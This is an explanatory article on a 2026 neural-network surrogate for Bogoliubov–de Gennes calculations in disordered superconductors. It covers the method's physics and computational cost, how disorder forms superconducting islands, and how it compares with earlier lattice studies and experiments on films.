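# A neural network for superconductors with defects: the 2026 work by physicists at MIPT, HSE University and MEPhI

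## What was announced, and the physics needed to follow it

Superconductors carry electric current without resistance below a critical temperature. Every real sample contains defects, and when they are strong enough, superconductivity persists in some parts of the sample and fades out in others. Physicists can calculate this pattern from known equations, but the amount of computation grows so fast with sample size that they usually do so only for small samples. In March 2026, physicists at three Russian institutions reported a neural network, a computer model that learns from examples, that predicts the pattern for samples much larger than those it learned from.

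The Center for Scientific Communication of the Moscow Institute of Physics and Technology (MIPT) announced the work, which MIPT physicists did with HSE University and the nuclear research university MEPhI. The Russian news site www1.ru reported it on 3 March under the headline "Artificial Intelligence to Find Superconductors". According to www1.ru, the physicists calculated small sections of a superconductor exactly, each 24×24 atoms in size, and trained the network on the results. The network then predicted the properties of structures of over 100×100 atoms. These structures have more than 10,000 atoms, at least seventeen times as many as the 576 in each training section. The site also says that the usual method, solving the Bogoliubov–de Gennes (BdG) equations directly, limits physicists to a few hundred atoms.

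The network calculates maps of superconducting "islands", so its most immediate use is to see how these islands form, how they interact, and when the material as a whole stops superconducting. According to the announcement, the method should also speed up the search for new stable superconductors and simplify the modelling of quantum transitions. These transitions presumably include the change from superconductor to insulator, which can happen at a fixed temperature when the amount of disorder crosses a threshold. Searching for new materials is a much longer step, since nothing in the report ties the calculation to any particular compound.

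The www1.ru report doesn't name any of the researchers. One is Vyacheslav Neverov of MIPT. MEPhI also lists him as an assistant in its Department of Solid-State Physics and Nanosystems, employed there since 2017. HSE describes him and Alexander Lukyanov as intern researchers who run superconductivity calculations on supercomputers built from graphics cards. Since 2022, the two have published a series of papers on disordered superconductors with Andrey Krasavin, Alexei Vagov and Mihail Croitoru. Those papers set out the physics that a network of this kind has to draw on.

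### Pairs, gap and order parameter

In an ordinary metal, electrons scatter off impurities and the vibrating atoms of the crystal, so the current loses energy. Below a superconductor's critical temperature, a weak attraction binds electrons of opposite spin into Cooper pairs. In conventional superconductors, this attraction comes from the crystal. One electron pulls nearby positive ions slightly toward itself, and the extra positive charge attracts a second electron. The pairs share a single quantum state, the condensate, and flow together.

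Breaking a pair takes a minimum energy of 2Δ, or Δ for each electron, where Δ is called the energy gap. Collisions in a cold material rarely supply that much, which is partly why the current keeps flowing. Heat breaks pairs, so the gap shrinks as the temperature rises and reaches zero at the critical temperature. John Bardeen, Leon Cooper and Robert Schrieffer published the standard theory, known by their initials as BCS, in 1957. According to BCS, the gap at absolute zero is about 1.76 times the critical temperature in energy units. Both are small in practice, and HSE notes that nearly all superconductors work only below −140 °C.

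The letter Δ also stands for the order parameter, a complex number defined at each point of the material. Its amplitude measures how strongly electrons are paired there. In a uniform conventional superconductor, this amplitude equals the energy gap, which is why the two share a symbol. In a disordered superconductor they can differ, because the order parameter varies from place to place. The order parameter also has a phase, an angle that governs the current. A supercurrent flows when the phase changes steadily from one end of the sample to the other, and no current flows when the phase is the same everywhere. A working superconductor therefore needs both electron pairs and phases that stay coordinated across the whole sample.

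The order parameter changes gradually from point to point. The distance over which it can change appreciably is the coherence length, which is also roughly the size of a Cooper pair. Disorder shortens the coherence length. In pure niobium, a common laboratory superconductor, it is about 40 nanometres, or more than a hundred atomic spacings. In the copper-oxide superconductors it is only a nanometre or two within the layers.

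### Why weak disorder does little harm

Disorder is random variation in a material. The news reports call it "defects", which include missing or surplus atoms, impurities and distortions of the crystal. In a perfect crystal, each electron state has a definite momentum, and a Cooper pair joins two states with opposite momenta and opposite spins. Impurities constantly scatter electrons from one momentum to another, so one would expect defects to disrupt the pairs.

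The American physicist Philip Anderson argued in 1959 that this hardly matters. He started from the exact states that a single electron can occupy among the impurities, however irregular those states are, because momentum does not properly describe electron states in a dirty metal. Non-magnetic impurities affect both spins equally, and the equation of motion still holds if time runs backwards, so every such state has a partner with the same energy, opposite spin and reversed motion. Electrons can pair in these partner states just as well as in states of opposite momentum.

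The effect on the critical temperature Tc then follows from the BCS formula:

kTc ≈ 1.13 E · exp(−1/(N·U))

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature to energy; E is the range of energies over which the attraction acts; U is the strength of the attraction; and N is the density of states, the number of electron states per unit of energy where the pairs form. Weak non-magnetic disorder barely changes E, N or U, so Tc also barely changes. Physicists call this result Anderson's theorem. The theorem does not cover magnetic impurities, which affect the two electrons in a pair differently and break pairs apart. It also does not cover unconventional superconductors in which Δ changes sign with the direction of an electron's motion, because scattering mixes the directions and averages Δ towards zero.

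Disorder can exceed the superconducting gap and still count as "weak", because it is compared with the energies of the electrons' ordinary motion through the crystal, which are far larger than the gap. *Robust parity-mixed superconductivity in disordered monolayer transition metal dichalcogenides* (2018) reports simulations of single-layer crystals with random site energies of 100 millielectronvolts, about ten times the energy scale of the superconductivity. The qualitative features of the clean material survived.

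Once disorder is strong on that larger scale, Anderson's argument no longer holds. It depends on the electron states spreading through the whole sample, so that all pairs have about the same average attraction and a single value of Δ applies everywhere. Strong disorder traps electron states in small regions, an effect called localization that Anderson himself had described in 1958. States in the same region overlap and attract strongly, but those in different regions barely overlap, so Δ becomes large in some places and small in others. In the BdG calculations in *Enhanced, phase coherent, multifractal-like, two-dimensional superconductivity* (2019), the order parameter grew steadily more uneven as the disorder increased, and the coherence length fell.

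The theorem has a second limit, which matters more here. It covers only the temperature at which pairs form, and pairs alone do not make a supercurrent. *Localization in materials with several conducting bands as a method to boost superconductivity* (Neverov, Lukyanov and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses two critical temperatures, a local one at which the condensate appears and a global one at which a supercurrent can flow. In its model of a material with two groups of electrons, strong disorder in one group raised that group's local critical temperature to about 1.8 times the clean value, because trapped electrons are closer together in energy and space and pair more readily. The same disorder broke the condensate into fragments that could not carry a supercurrent across the sample without the other, clean group of electrons. Strong disorder can thus strengthen pairing while weakening superconductivity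 in the same material. No formula for a uniform metal describes this, so Δ has to be calculated point by point.

### The grid that stands in for a material

To do so physicists replace the material with a simple model. Neverov, Lukyanov and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Short-Range (Gaussian) Disorder Correlations on Superconducting Characteristics*, use a standard one, the attractive Hubbard model on a flat square lattice. Electrons live on the sites of the grid, at most two to a site and then with opposite spins. The energy of the system is

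H = −t · (hops between neighbouring sites) + Σ (Vᵢ − μ) nᵢ − U Σ nᵢ↑ nᵢ↓

where the sums run over all sites i. The hopping energy t sets how easily an electron moves to one of its four neighbours. The number of electrons on site i is nᵢ, and nᵢ↑ and nᵢ↓ count those with spin up and spin down. The last term lowers the energy by U whenever two electrons share a site; it is the attraction that makes pairs, reduced to its simplest form (the 2024 paper writes g for it). Vᵢ is the random energy of site i and represents the disorder. The chemical potential μ adjusts the average number of electrons, which Neverov and colleagues set to 0.875 per site.

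Only the ratios of these energies matter, so they are expressed in units of t. When V = 0, all sites are identical and Δ is the same across the grid. As V approaches and then exceeds t, electrons increasingly concentrate on the low-energy sites.

The random energies can be drawn in several ways, and the meaning of V depends on the method. The simplest is to pick each Vᵢ independently from a fixed range. In the 2024 paper, V is the typical size of the fluctuations, and a second parameter makes the energies of neighbouring sites similar, as they would be if a defect's influence extended slightly beyond its own position. In the 2025 paper, a randomly chosen set of impurity sites all have energy V, and the rest have zero. Each draw gives a different map of Δ, even at the same disorder strength. Neverov and colleagues averaged their 2024 results over 20 draws for each setting.

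The 2024 calculations used a grid of 24×24 sites, the size that www1.ru gives as "24×24 atoms". An "atom" in the news reports is a site of such a grid, with no chemical identity, electron shells or position in the crystal of a named compound. A site need not represent an atom at all. Neverov and colleagues point out in the 2025 paper that the grid can equally represent a continuous superconductor divided into cells, provided the cells are small compared with the coherence length.

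The grid is very different from a literal piece of metal, as a rough comparison with niobium shows. Twenty-four niobium atoms in a row span about 8 nanometres, a fifth of the coherence length of the pure metal, so a patch of that size would be too small for even one Cooper pair. Pairs on the model grid are much smaller. With an attraction of twice the hopping energy, the 2025 paper reports a coherence length of about four sites without disorder and about two with it. This strong attraction keeps the pairs small enough to fit on a grid that a computer can handle, but it also exaggerates the gap, which is about 0.2t in the clean case. If t were one electronvolt, a reasonable value for a metal, the BCS ratio would give a critical temperature above 1,000 kelvin, which no one proposes for a real material. The hope is that the pattern of strong and weak regions depends more on ratios, such as that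 of V to t, than on the absolute numbers.

### Learning from solved examples

A neural network is a long formula with many adjustable numbers, called weights. It turns one list of numbers into another by passing it through several layers. Each layer forms weighted sums of the previous layer's results and applies a simple non-linear rule to them. In supervised training, a programmer supplies examples for which the right output is already known. The computer measures the error in the network's output, shifts every weight a little in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats this many thousands of times. *Machine learning on the electron-boson mechanism in superconductors* (2020) describes a small network that takes in 300 numbers, passes them through layers of 500 and 800, and puts out 1,000. Its designers trained it on 81 per cent of their examples, used 9 per cent to monitor the training,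 and kept back 10 per cent for a final test. This test is essential because a network with enough weights can reproduce its training examples almost perfectly and still fail on new ones.

Simulated superconductors make good training data because a computer can generate as many as time allows, each with a known correct answer. Hložný, Haniš and colleagues (2026), in *Machine learning protocol to identify pairing symmetries via quasiparticle interference imaging*, trained a network on about 5,000 simulated images of the ripples that electrons form around an impurity in a single layer of niobium diselenide, and tested it on about 250 more. Their network works backwards from the visible pattern to the type of pairing that caused it, whereas the Moscow network predicts the distribution of superconductivity from the disorder. The Moscow network is therefore a surrogate model, a fast trained substitute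 for a slow calculation.

Neural networks are ordinarily tested on new examples of the kind they trained on. The Moscow physicists set a harder test by using samples of 100×100 sites, far larger than any in the training set. *Learning Disordered Topological Phases by Statistical Recovery of Symmetry* (2017) offers some precedent. Its network trained only on clean superconductors and then classified disordered ones by phase, in agreement with two conventional methods of calculation. But that network only had to choose among a few labels, while a surrogate for the BdG equations has to give a value of Δ at every site. Each of the surrogate's training examples is a complete solution of those equations for one random arrangement of defects.

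## The Bogoliubov–de Gennes equations and why large samples are expensive

The attraction U makes the Hubbard model hard to solve. It acts between two electrons at a time, so each electron's behavior depends on where all the others are. Each site can be empty or hold a spin-up electron, a spin-down electron or both, so a 24×24 grid has 4⁵⁷⁶ possible arrangements, a number with 347 digits. In general, the exact quantum state has an amplitude for each one.

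The BdG equations avoid this by using mean-field theory, an approximation in which each electron responds to the average effect of the others. The averages can differ from site to site, as they must in a disordered sample, but the theory leaves out fluctuations around them. This reduces a problem whose size is a 347-digit number to a matrix with 1,152 rows. The "accurate calculations" that www1.ru mentions are therefore accurate only within the mean-field approximation.

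### The equations on a lattice

Because the condensate can supply or absorb a pair of electrons, an excitation in a superconductor is part electron and part hole, a hole being a missing electron. Let m number the excitations. Each has an energy Eₘ, an electron amplitude uₘ(i) at every site i, and a hole amplitude vₘ(i). The lattice equations, as set out by Ghosal, Randeria and Trivedi, in *Inhomogeneous Pairing in Highly Disordered s-wave Superconductors*, are

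−t Σⱼ uₘ(j) + (Vᵢ − μ − U nᵢ/2) uₘ(i) + Δᵢ vₘ(i) = Eₘ uₘ(i)

+t Σⱼ vₘ(j) − (Vᵢ − μ − U nᵢ/2) vₘ(i) + Δᵢ uₘ(i) = Eₘ vₘ(i)

where j runs over the four neighbours of site i. The hopping energy t, the random site energy Vᵢ, the chemical potential μ and the attraction U are those of the Hubbard model, and nᵢ now means the average number of electrons on site i. Without the Δᵢ term, the first line is the ordinary quantum equation for one electron hopping between sites of uneven energy. The second line is the same equation for a hole, with the signs reversed. The order parameter Δᵢ couples the two. The term U nᵢ/2, called the Hartree shift, is the average attraction from electrons already on the site, and it lowers the energy of well-filled sites further.

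Without a magnetic field, all these quantities can be real numbers. A sample of N sites has N electron equations and N hole equations, which together form a 2N × 2N matrix. Diagonalising the matrix means finding its eigenvectors, which are the sets of amplitudes that solve the equations, and its eigenvalues, which are the corresponding energies.

The trouble is that the matrix already contains Δᵢ and nᵢ, and both depend on the solution:

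Δᵢ = U Σₘ uₘ(i) vₘ(i)

nᵢ = 2 Σₘ vₘ(i)²

The sums run over the excitations with positive energy, and the formulas hold at absolute zero. At a temperature T, each term in the sum for Δᵢ gains a factor tanh(Eₘ/2kT), which shrinks as the sample warms, weakening the pairing.

Physicists deal with the circularity by going round it until the numbers settle:

1. Guess Δ and the electron density at every site.
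2. Build the matrix from these guesses and the random site energies.
3. Diagonalise it.
4. Compute the new Δ and density at every site from the eigenvectors, adjusting μ to keep the average density at its chosen value.
5. Compare the new values with the old. If they differ by more than a set tolerance at any site, return to step 2 with updated values.

The result is a self-consistent solution, in which the order parameter put into the equations equals the one they give back, to within a chosen tolerance. Stosiek, Lang and Evers (2019), in *Self-consistent-field ensembles of disordered Hamiltonians*, stopped once no site's value changed by more than a fixed percentage per round, which they set between 0.1 and 3 per cent.

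The result can depend on the starting guess. If Δ starts at zero everywhere, the loop returns zero everywhere, even when a superconducting solution has lower energy. There can also be several non-zero solutions. Ghosal and colleagues checked that different guesses led to the same answer in their disordered samples. Varada, Kobiałka and colleagues (2026), in *Nonuniform superconducting states from Majorana flat bands*, studied a magnetic system with competing solutions, so they ran at least three guesses for each setting and kept the result with the lowest free energy.

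### One site, worked through

On a grid with a single site, the whole loop reduces to one line of arithmetic. The electron has nowhere to hop, so only the site's energy relative to the Fermi level matters, the Fermi level being the energy up to which electrons fill the available states. Call this relative energy ξ and hold it fixed. The matrix then has the rows (ξ, Δ) and (Δ, −ξ). Its positive eigenvalue is E = √(ξ² + Δ²), and the product uv for that eigenvector is Δ/2E. At absolute zero, one round of the loop therefore replaces Δ with

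UΔ / (2√(ξ² + Δ²))

A non-zero Δ stops changing when the square root equals U/2, which gives

Δ = √(U²/4 − ξ²)

This solution exists only if |ξ| is smaller than U/2. Otherwise every round makes Δ smaller and the loop ends at zero.

With U = 2 and ξ = 0.6, a starting guess of 0.5 becomes about 0.64, 0.73 and 0.77 in successive rounds, approaching √(1 − 0.36) = 0.8. If ξ is 1.2 instead, the same guess falls to about 0.38, 0.31 and 0.25, and eventually approaches zero.

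The electron density explains the difference. On this single site it equals 1 − ξ/E, which is 0.4 electrons in the first case and zero in the second. Pairing requires a quantum mixture of the empty and doubly occupied states, and a site whose energy is too far from the Fermi level is either empty or full. On larger grids, Dubi, Meir and Avishai (2007), in *Island formation in disordered superconducting thin films at finite magnetic fields*, likewise found the largest order parameter where the effective site energy was close to the Fermi level, so that the occupation could fluctuate between zero and two electrons.

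The example also shows the weakness of mean-field theory. A truly isolated site holds a definite number of electrons, so its exact order parameter is zero. The theory gives 0.8 because it leaves out fluctuations, which matter most in a system this small.

The number of rounds the loop needs also depends on the site. Close to the solution, each round multiplies the remaining error by 4ξ²/U². For ξ = 0.6 this factor is 0.36, and seven rounds cut the error a thousandfold. For ξ = 0.95, just inside the threshold, the factor is 0.90 and the same reduction takes 68 rounds. A strongly disordered sample probably contains many sites near the point where pairing disappears, which may be one reason Ghosal and colleagues needed more rounds as they increased the disorder.

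Without hopping, a physicist could solve a sample of any size one site at a time. Hopping connects each site to its neighbours and, through them, to the rest of the grid, so all 2N equations have to be solved together. A site with |ξ| above U/2 can then have some pairing because of the sites around it.

### What a large sample costs

Standard routines for diagonalising a matrix simplify it one row at a time, and each step changes a large share of the remaining entries. The number of rows is proportional to N and the number of entries to N², so the time grows as N³.

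A 24×24 sample has 576 sites and gives a matrix of side 1,152, while a 100×100 sample has 10,000 sites and gives one of side 20,000. The larger matrix has a side about 17.4 times as long, and the work grows as the cube of the side, so each round of the loop takes about 5,200 times as much work. If a round takes one second on the small grid, it takes 87 minutes on the large one. At those speeds, a modest study of 20 random samples with 100 rounds each would take about half an hour on the small grid and four months on the large one. A faster computer would shorten both times but not change their ratio. Memory is less of a problem, since the larger matrix takes up 3.2 gigabytes at the usual precision and fits in an ordinary workstation.

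Many studies need far more than 20 samples. Ghosal and colleagues averaged over 12 to 15 samples for each strength of disorder, but Stosiek and colleagues typically used several hundred because they wanted the full statistical distribution of Δ.

Solving 17 small samples takes far less computing time than solving one 100×100 sample with as many sites, so small samples are the better choice for plain averages over sites. The large sample is worth the extra time only if it shows something that doesn't fit on the small grid.

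Whether a lattice is large enough depends on the coherence length. At U = 1.5t, Ghosal and colleagues estimated it at about ten sites without disorder, so their typical 24×24 grid was less than two and a half coherence lengths across. Weaker, more realistic attraction makes the coherence length longer. Stosiek and colleagues wrote that earlier numerical work couldn't reach the most interesting regime, where the coherence length is much longer than the spacing between sites. Pen-and-paper calculations could reach it, but only by giving up full self-consistency. Varada and colleagues say they chose a strong attraction, U = 2t (V = 2t in their notation), to keep the lattice manageable.

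### Solving the equations without diagonalising

The loop needs only two numbers per site, Δᵢ and nᵢ, but diagonalisation produces 2N eigenvectors with 2N entries each. The kernel polynomial method computes the two numbers directly.

At absolute zero, both numbers come from a step function of the matrix, which counts states below the Fermi level in full and ignores those above it. The method replaces the step with a long polynomial built from Chebyshev polynomials, a standard family, so that the computer can work by repeated multiplication. It starts with a column of numbers that is 1 at a chosen site and 0 everywhere else, multiplies it repeatedly by the matrix, and adds up the results with known weights. Each multiplication takes little computation because a row of the BdG matrix has only six non-zero entries: four for the neighbours, one for the site's own energy and one for Δᵢ.

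In *The Kernel Polynomial Method*, a review of such techniques, Weiße, Wellein and colleagues (2006) stress that the computing resources needed grow only in proportion to the size of the problem. In the BdG loop, this scaling applies to the calculation for one starting site. Δ has to be found at all N sites, so the total work grows as N². Going from 24×24 to 100×100 sites therefore takes about 300 times the work per round, compared with 5,200 times for diagonalisation.

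The method is approximate because a finite polynomial can't reproduce a sharp step. It blurs the energies slightly, and the blur has to be smaller than the superconducting gap. In one set of calculations, Stosiek and colleagues used polynomials of order 1,024 for an attraction of 3t, 3,072 for 1.5t and 8,192 for 0.8t. Weak attraction therefore requires both larger samples and more computation for each one.

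With this solver, the researchers treated samples of 192×192 sites, in some cases close to a thousand of them for one setting. To save iterations, they solved for Δ in one random sample, scaled up its disorder, and used the old solution as the first guess for the new one. Full diagonalisation can still compete at around 1,000 sites, they note, so it is a sensible way to make 24×24 training examples.

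Nagai (2020), in *N-independent Localized Krylov Bogoliubov-de Gennes Method*, made the work per site independent of the size of the sample, so a round of the loop takes time proportional to N. A column that starts at one site spreads by only one site with each multiplication, so at first nearly all its entries are zero. Nagai's program skips the zeros and drops every entry smaller than one millionth. In timings on a non-repeating tiling with 240 processor cores, a round took 440 seconds for 143,806 sites and 1,265 seconds for 375,971, or 2.9 times as long for 2.6 times as many sites. N³ growth would have made it 18 times as long.

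Nagai also solved a square grid of 1,008×1,008 sites, more than a million, in 120 rounds. The grid had no random disorder, and Δ varied because of vortices, small whirls of supercurrent that a magnetic field creates. The attraction was 2.4t, and the polynomial order was only 200. Stosiek and colleagues needed order 8,192 for weak attraction. A polynomial of that order can connect any two sites in a 192×192 sample, so the program would save work only by dropping entries small enough to ignore. Nagai's million-site calculation had favourable conditions, and a weakly paired, disordered film would be harder to solve.

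### Fewer rounds, or simpler assumptions

Other physicists keep the diagonalisation and reduce the number of rounds. The plain loop replaces Δ with the new value each time. Canyellas, Katsnelson and Bagrov (2026), in *Extended Hubbard model on fractals*, instead move Δ by a fraction of the difference, and they adjust the fraction with rules borrowed from the training of neural networks. For their larger lattices they too switch to the kernel polynomial method. Varada and colleagues use the Barzilai–Borwein method, an adaptive rule that can also move Δ by more than the full difference. In the one-site example, moving Δ by one and a half times the difference gives 0.71, 0.79 and 0.7996 in three rounds, while the plain loop reaches only 0.77. Such schemes don't change the answer once the loop has converged, and each round of diagonalisation still takes computing time that grows as N³.

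Assuming something about the answer in advance reduces the computation further. *High-resolution real-space evaluation of the self-energy operator of disordered lattices* (2021), which includes a calculation for graphene with a few scattered impurities, assumes that Δ has one uniform value away from the impurities and the same pattern within a small circle around each of them. The loop then has to find only one background value and one pattern, however many impurities there are. This is reasonable when the impurities are far apart and Δ recovers within a few unit cells. It can't work when every site has its own random energy, because no two neighbourhoods are alike.

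A supercell calculation treats the sample as one tile in an endless pattern of identical tiles. It solves the equations for a single tile several times, each time with a different phase shift between neighbouring tiles. The computing time grows in proportion to the number of phase shifts, which is much slower than N³ growth, and the energy levels are as finely spaced as in a far larger sample. But the disorder repeats from tile to tile, so the calculation can't include any irregularity larger than the tile.

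A more tempting shortcut diagonalises the sample only once, with superconductivity switched off. It then solves for one value of Δ for each resulting electron state, using an equation with the same form as the one-site formula, summed over the states. Ghosal and colleagues found that their version of this shortcut captured many features of the full solution qualitatively. But when Stosiek and colleagues compared the maps of Δ side by side, the shortcut gave a fairly even speckle where the full calculation gave superconducting islands. When they used the site energies from the full solution, with the Hartree shift included, the first signs of islands appeared, but the contrast was much too weak.

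The two verdicts differ less than they seem to, because Ghosal and colleagues also stressed the importance of a Hartree shift that varies from site to site. Still, the comparison shows that a fast substitute, including a neural network, can get the general level of Δ about right but lose the pattern that made the calculation interesting.

### Is the limit really a few hundred atoms?

The limit of a few hundred atoms that www1.ru gave is roughly right, if a little low, for the standard method applied to random disorder. The two-dimensional BdG calculations among the earlier self-consistent studies listed by Stosiek and colleagues used grids of 12 to 38 sites a side, or 144 to 1,444 sites in total. Dubi and colleagues call their solution "locally self-consistent", which means that they ran the full loop until Δ settled at every site, with no shortcut for size. They mapped single samples of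 up to 40×40 sites but used 16×16 sites when averaging over 25 samples.

The figure is wrong by a wide margin as a limit on what the equations allow. In *Exploring the vortex phase diagram of Bogoliubov-de Gennes disordered superconductors*, Fan and García-García (2022) solved the self-consistent equations for disordered lattices of up to 100×100 sites, the size to which the Moscow physicists applied their network. They included a magnetic field, which makes Δ a complex number and complicates the boundaries of the sample. They also report that convergence slowed substantially at strong disorder, so these results took considerable computing resources.

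| Calculation | Largest grid | Sites | Random disorder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ghosal and colleagues | 36×36 | 1,296 | Yes |
| Dubi and colleagues | 40×40 | 1,600 | Yes |
| Varada and colleagues | 120×46 | 5,520 | No |
| Fan and García-García | 100×100 | 10,000 | Yes |
| Stosiek and colleagues | 192×192 | 36,864 | Yes |
| Nagai | 1,008×1,008 | 1,016,064 | No |

The 2026 calculation by Varada and colleagues uses a small grid compared with the others, 120 sites by 46, but it is the most informative about plain diagonalisation. The magnetic pattern in their model mixes the two spins, so each site takes up four rows of the matrix instead of the two in the ordinary model. This gives a matrix with 22,080 rows, slightly more than a 100×100 sample of the ordinary model needs. They diagonalised it repeatedly for a range of chemical potentials and magnetic fields. The conventional method can therefore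 handle a 100×100 sample, though hundreds of random samples of that size would still take a lot of computation.

"A few hundred" sites better describes the limit for quantum Monte Carlo, which includes the fluctuations that mean-field theory leaves out but can only handle smaller samples. Corsino, Freire and Banerjee (2026), in *Emergent superconductivity upon disordering a topological insulator*, used it on grids of 8 to 20 sites a side, or 64 to 400 sites in total. They placed their impurities in a regular pattern and say that the main features persist when the positions are random.

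Physicists had already solved larger disordered samples by 2019, so the Moscow network's sample size is not new. The kernel polynomial method has also been in regular use since then. *Disordered thin-film superconductors*, the abstract of a talk on that solver, lists later studies that used it, one of them with experimentalists. A trained network can offer a shorter time per sample, since it needs neither a matrix nor a loop. The fair comparison for that gain is with the kernel polynomial method. If that method and diagonalisation take equally long at 24×24 sites, the kernel polynomial method is about 17 times faster at 100×100, and a comparison with diagonalisation alone would credit the network with that speedup.

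## How defects break a superconductor into islands

When disorder is weak, Δ is easy to predict with a surrogate for the BdG equations because it is nearly the same at every site. Prediction becomes hard once the disorder is comparable to the hopping energy t, because the map of Δ then has large features that don't appear in the site energies.

Ghosal and colleagues calculated these maps in 2001. They drew each site energy independently from the range −V to V, so V sets the strength of the disorder. On their usual 24×24 grid, with an attraction of 1.5t and 0.875 electrons per site, Δ was 0.153t everywhere without disorder. At V = 0.1t, nearly all sites stayed close to that value. At V = t, the values varied widely, and at V = 2t, many sites had a Δ close to zero.

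The sites with a large Δ cluster together. In the maps for V = 3t, they form superconducting islands several sites across, surrounded by sites where Δ almost vanishes. The site energies don't cluster this way, since each one is independent of its neighbours. The electron density doesn't either. Its values at two sites are unrelated beyond a distance of about one site, while the values of Δ stay correlated over several. The coherence length sets the size of the islands. A network therefore can't predict Δ at a site from that site's energy alone and must also use information from the surrounding sites.

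Islands form where the site energy, including the Hartree shift, is close to the Fermi level, as the one-site example suggested. At strong disorder, most sites are nearly full or nearly empty, and the remaining sites form the islands. A 24×24 sample contains only a modest number of islands, so a larger one would be useful for studying how they link up over longer distances.

### Pairs, gap and current come apart

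In a clean superconductor, the order parameter, the energy gap and the superfluid stiffness all vanish at the same critical temperature. The stiffness is the energy cost of twisting the phase of the order parameter across the sample, and without it no supercurrent flows. Any of the three can serve as a test for superconductivity in a clean material. In the calculations by Ghosal and colleagues at absolute zero, strong disorder affected each of them differently:

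| Quantity | Without disorder | With strong disorder |
|---|---|---|
| Order parameter Δ | 0.153t at every site | Large on islands, near zero between them |
| Energy gap | 0.153t | Never zero; falls at first, then grows with disorder |
| Superfluid stiffness | Far larger than the gap | Almost a hundred times lower, and far smaller than the gap |

Surprisingly, the gap survives even though Δ is near zero over much of the sample. The sites in the sea are either low in energy and already full, or high in energy and empty. Removing an electron from a full site takes a lot of energy, as does adding one to an empty site. Adding or removing an electron takes the least energy at sites near the Fermi level, but these are on the islands, where it still requires the pairing energy. In every sample that Ghosal and colleagues checked, the lowest-energy excitations were on the islands.

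They also explain why the gap grows again. Strong disorder traps an electron state in a region about ζ sites across, where ζ is the localization length. Two electrons trapped in the same region of ζ² sites meet on one site roughly 1/ζ² of the time, so the attraction between them is about U/ζ², or half that for each electron:

gap ≈ U / (2ζ²)

With U = 1.5t, a localization length of three sites gives a gap of 0.08t. A length of two sites gives 0.19t, which is larger than in the clean material, because tighter confinement makes the pairs stronger. The gap falls at weak disorder because the disorder slightly lowers the number of electron states near the Fermi level.

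The stiffness falls because a twist in the phase concentrates where the coupling is weakest. *Inhomogeneous phase stiffness in two-dimensional s-wave disordered superconductors* (2025) models the energy as a sum over neighbouring sites of −J cos(θᵢ − θⱼ), where θ is the phase and J is the strength of the coupling between the two sites. A small phase difference φ across a link adds an energy of Jφ²/2. Suppose one end of a row of ten links, all with J = 1, is twisted by a fixed amount relative to the other. If a single link weakens to J = 0.01, the average coupling drops by only 10 per cent, but 92 per cent of the twist moves into the weak link and the energy of the whole row falls elevenfold. In two dimensions a current can flow around one weak link, so the loss is smaller until weak links join into a barrier across the sample.

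An error of 0.01t in a surrogate's prediction makes little difference on an island, but between islands it may determine whether they are connected at all. The islands dominate the average error over all sites, so that average could be very small even when the predicted stiffness is far off. A map of Δ also doesn't give the stiffness directly. Ghosal and colleagues calculated it from all the electron and hole amplitudes, so a physicist with a predicted map still has to diagonalise the matrix once, though without repeating the loop.

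Stiffness starts to fall long before islands appear. Anderson's theorem protects only the critical temperature, and *Supercurrent flow in inhomogeneous superconductors* (2024) points out that the stiffness still depends on the amount of disorder. *Superpotentials, flat bands and the role of Quantum Geometry* (2025) gives the example of a lattice with an added potential in patches of 4×4 sites. Random site energies of up to ±t barely changed the lattice's mean-field critical temperature. But with a weak attraction of 0.5t, the energy scale of the stiffness was only about as large as that temperature, whereas in a clean weakly coupled superconductor it would be much larger.

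### From superconductor to insulator

In the BdG calculations, the stiffness becomes very small but never reaches zero, because mean-field theory keeps the phases of all the islands perfectly aligned when no twist is applied. The calculations therefore never produce an insulator.

The phases of real islands fluctuate. An island's phase and the number of pairs on it can't both be definite, for the same reason that a particle can't have both a definite position and a definite momentum. Pairs hopping between islands keep the phases aligned, but the energy needed to charge an island tends to fix its number of pairs, which makes its phase uncertain. As the gaps between islands widen, hopping weakens and the phases fluctuate more.

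Ghosal and colleagues added these fluctuations afterwards, in a simplified model that gives every link the same average coupling. If X is the fraction of the BdG stiffness that survives, then

X = exp(−√(α/X))

where α measures the strength of the fluctuations and grows as the BdG stiffness falls. At α = 0.3, about 44 per cent of the stiffness survives. Because the reduced stiffness lets the phases fluctuate still more, the decline feeds on itself, and above α = 4/e², or about 0.54, the equation has no solution except zero stiffness. In their samples this happened at V = 1.75t. They regard the sudden final drop, from 14 per cent to nothing, as an artefact of the approximation. The position of the threshold is more trustworthy: for an attraction of 4t, where a comparison was possible, it agreed reasonably well with quantum Monte Carlo.

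Beyond the threshold, the material is an insulator that still contains electron pairs. It keeps its energy gap because the lowest excitations are located on individual islands and hardly depend on whether the islands' phases match. Strong disorder therefore stops the supercurrent without breaking the pairs, unlike heat, which breaks them in a clean, weakly coupled superconductor.

Ghosal and colleagues started with even disorder and still got grains, which changed how physicists thought about thin films. They had expected superconductivity to fail differently in two kinds of film. In films made of visible grains, the grains would lose their common phase, while in evenly disordered films, pairing itself would collapse.

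It also limits what a network trained only on BdG solutions can do. The network's maps can show islands shrinking and moving farther apart, but finding the level of disorder at which the sample becomes insulating requires a further calculation of the phases.

### Islands in real films

Experiments on strongly disordered films confirm that an energy gap can exist without a supercurrent. Indium oxide films become superconducting at about 2 kelvin, but Khvalyuk and colleagues (2024) note that they already have an energy gap, equivalent to about 5 kelvin, above that temperature. As the films cool, something close to pairing is therefore present before the resistance disappears.

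Seeing the islands themselves requires a scanning tunnelling microscope. Its tip sits just above the surface, and how the current changes with voltage shows how many electron states are available at each energy at that spot. In a superconductor, a plot of these states against voltage has a dip around zero, called the gap, with a peak at each edge. Ghosal and colleagues predicted that these "coherence peaks" would be clear on the islands and washed out in the sea between them.

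Lemarié, Kamlapure and colleagues (2012), in *Universal scaling of the order-parameter distribution in strongly disordered superconductors*, mapped three films of niobium nitride with different amounts of disorder. The films lost their resistance at 6.4, 2.9 and 1.65 kelvin, with the most disordered film at the lowest temperature. At half a kelvin, they recorded curves at points about 6 nanometres apart across a 200×200-nanometre area. They divided each curve by the average curve at 8 kelvin, where the films were no longer superconducting, and used the height of the remaining peaks as a measure of the local order parameter.

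The peak height varied smoothly over a few tens of nanometres, and the spread of values widened as the disorder increased. The size of the gap hardly varied across the surface. This roughly matches the prediction that the order parameter becomes uneven while the gap survives. But Ghosal and colleagues had also expected the gap to be larger in the sea than on the islands, which doesn't fit the nearly uniform gap.

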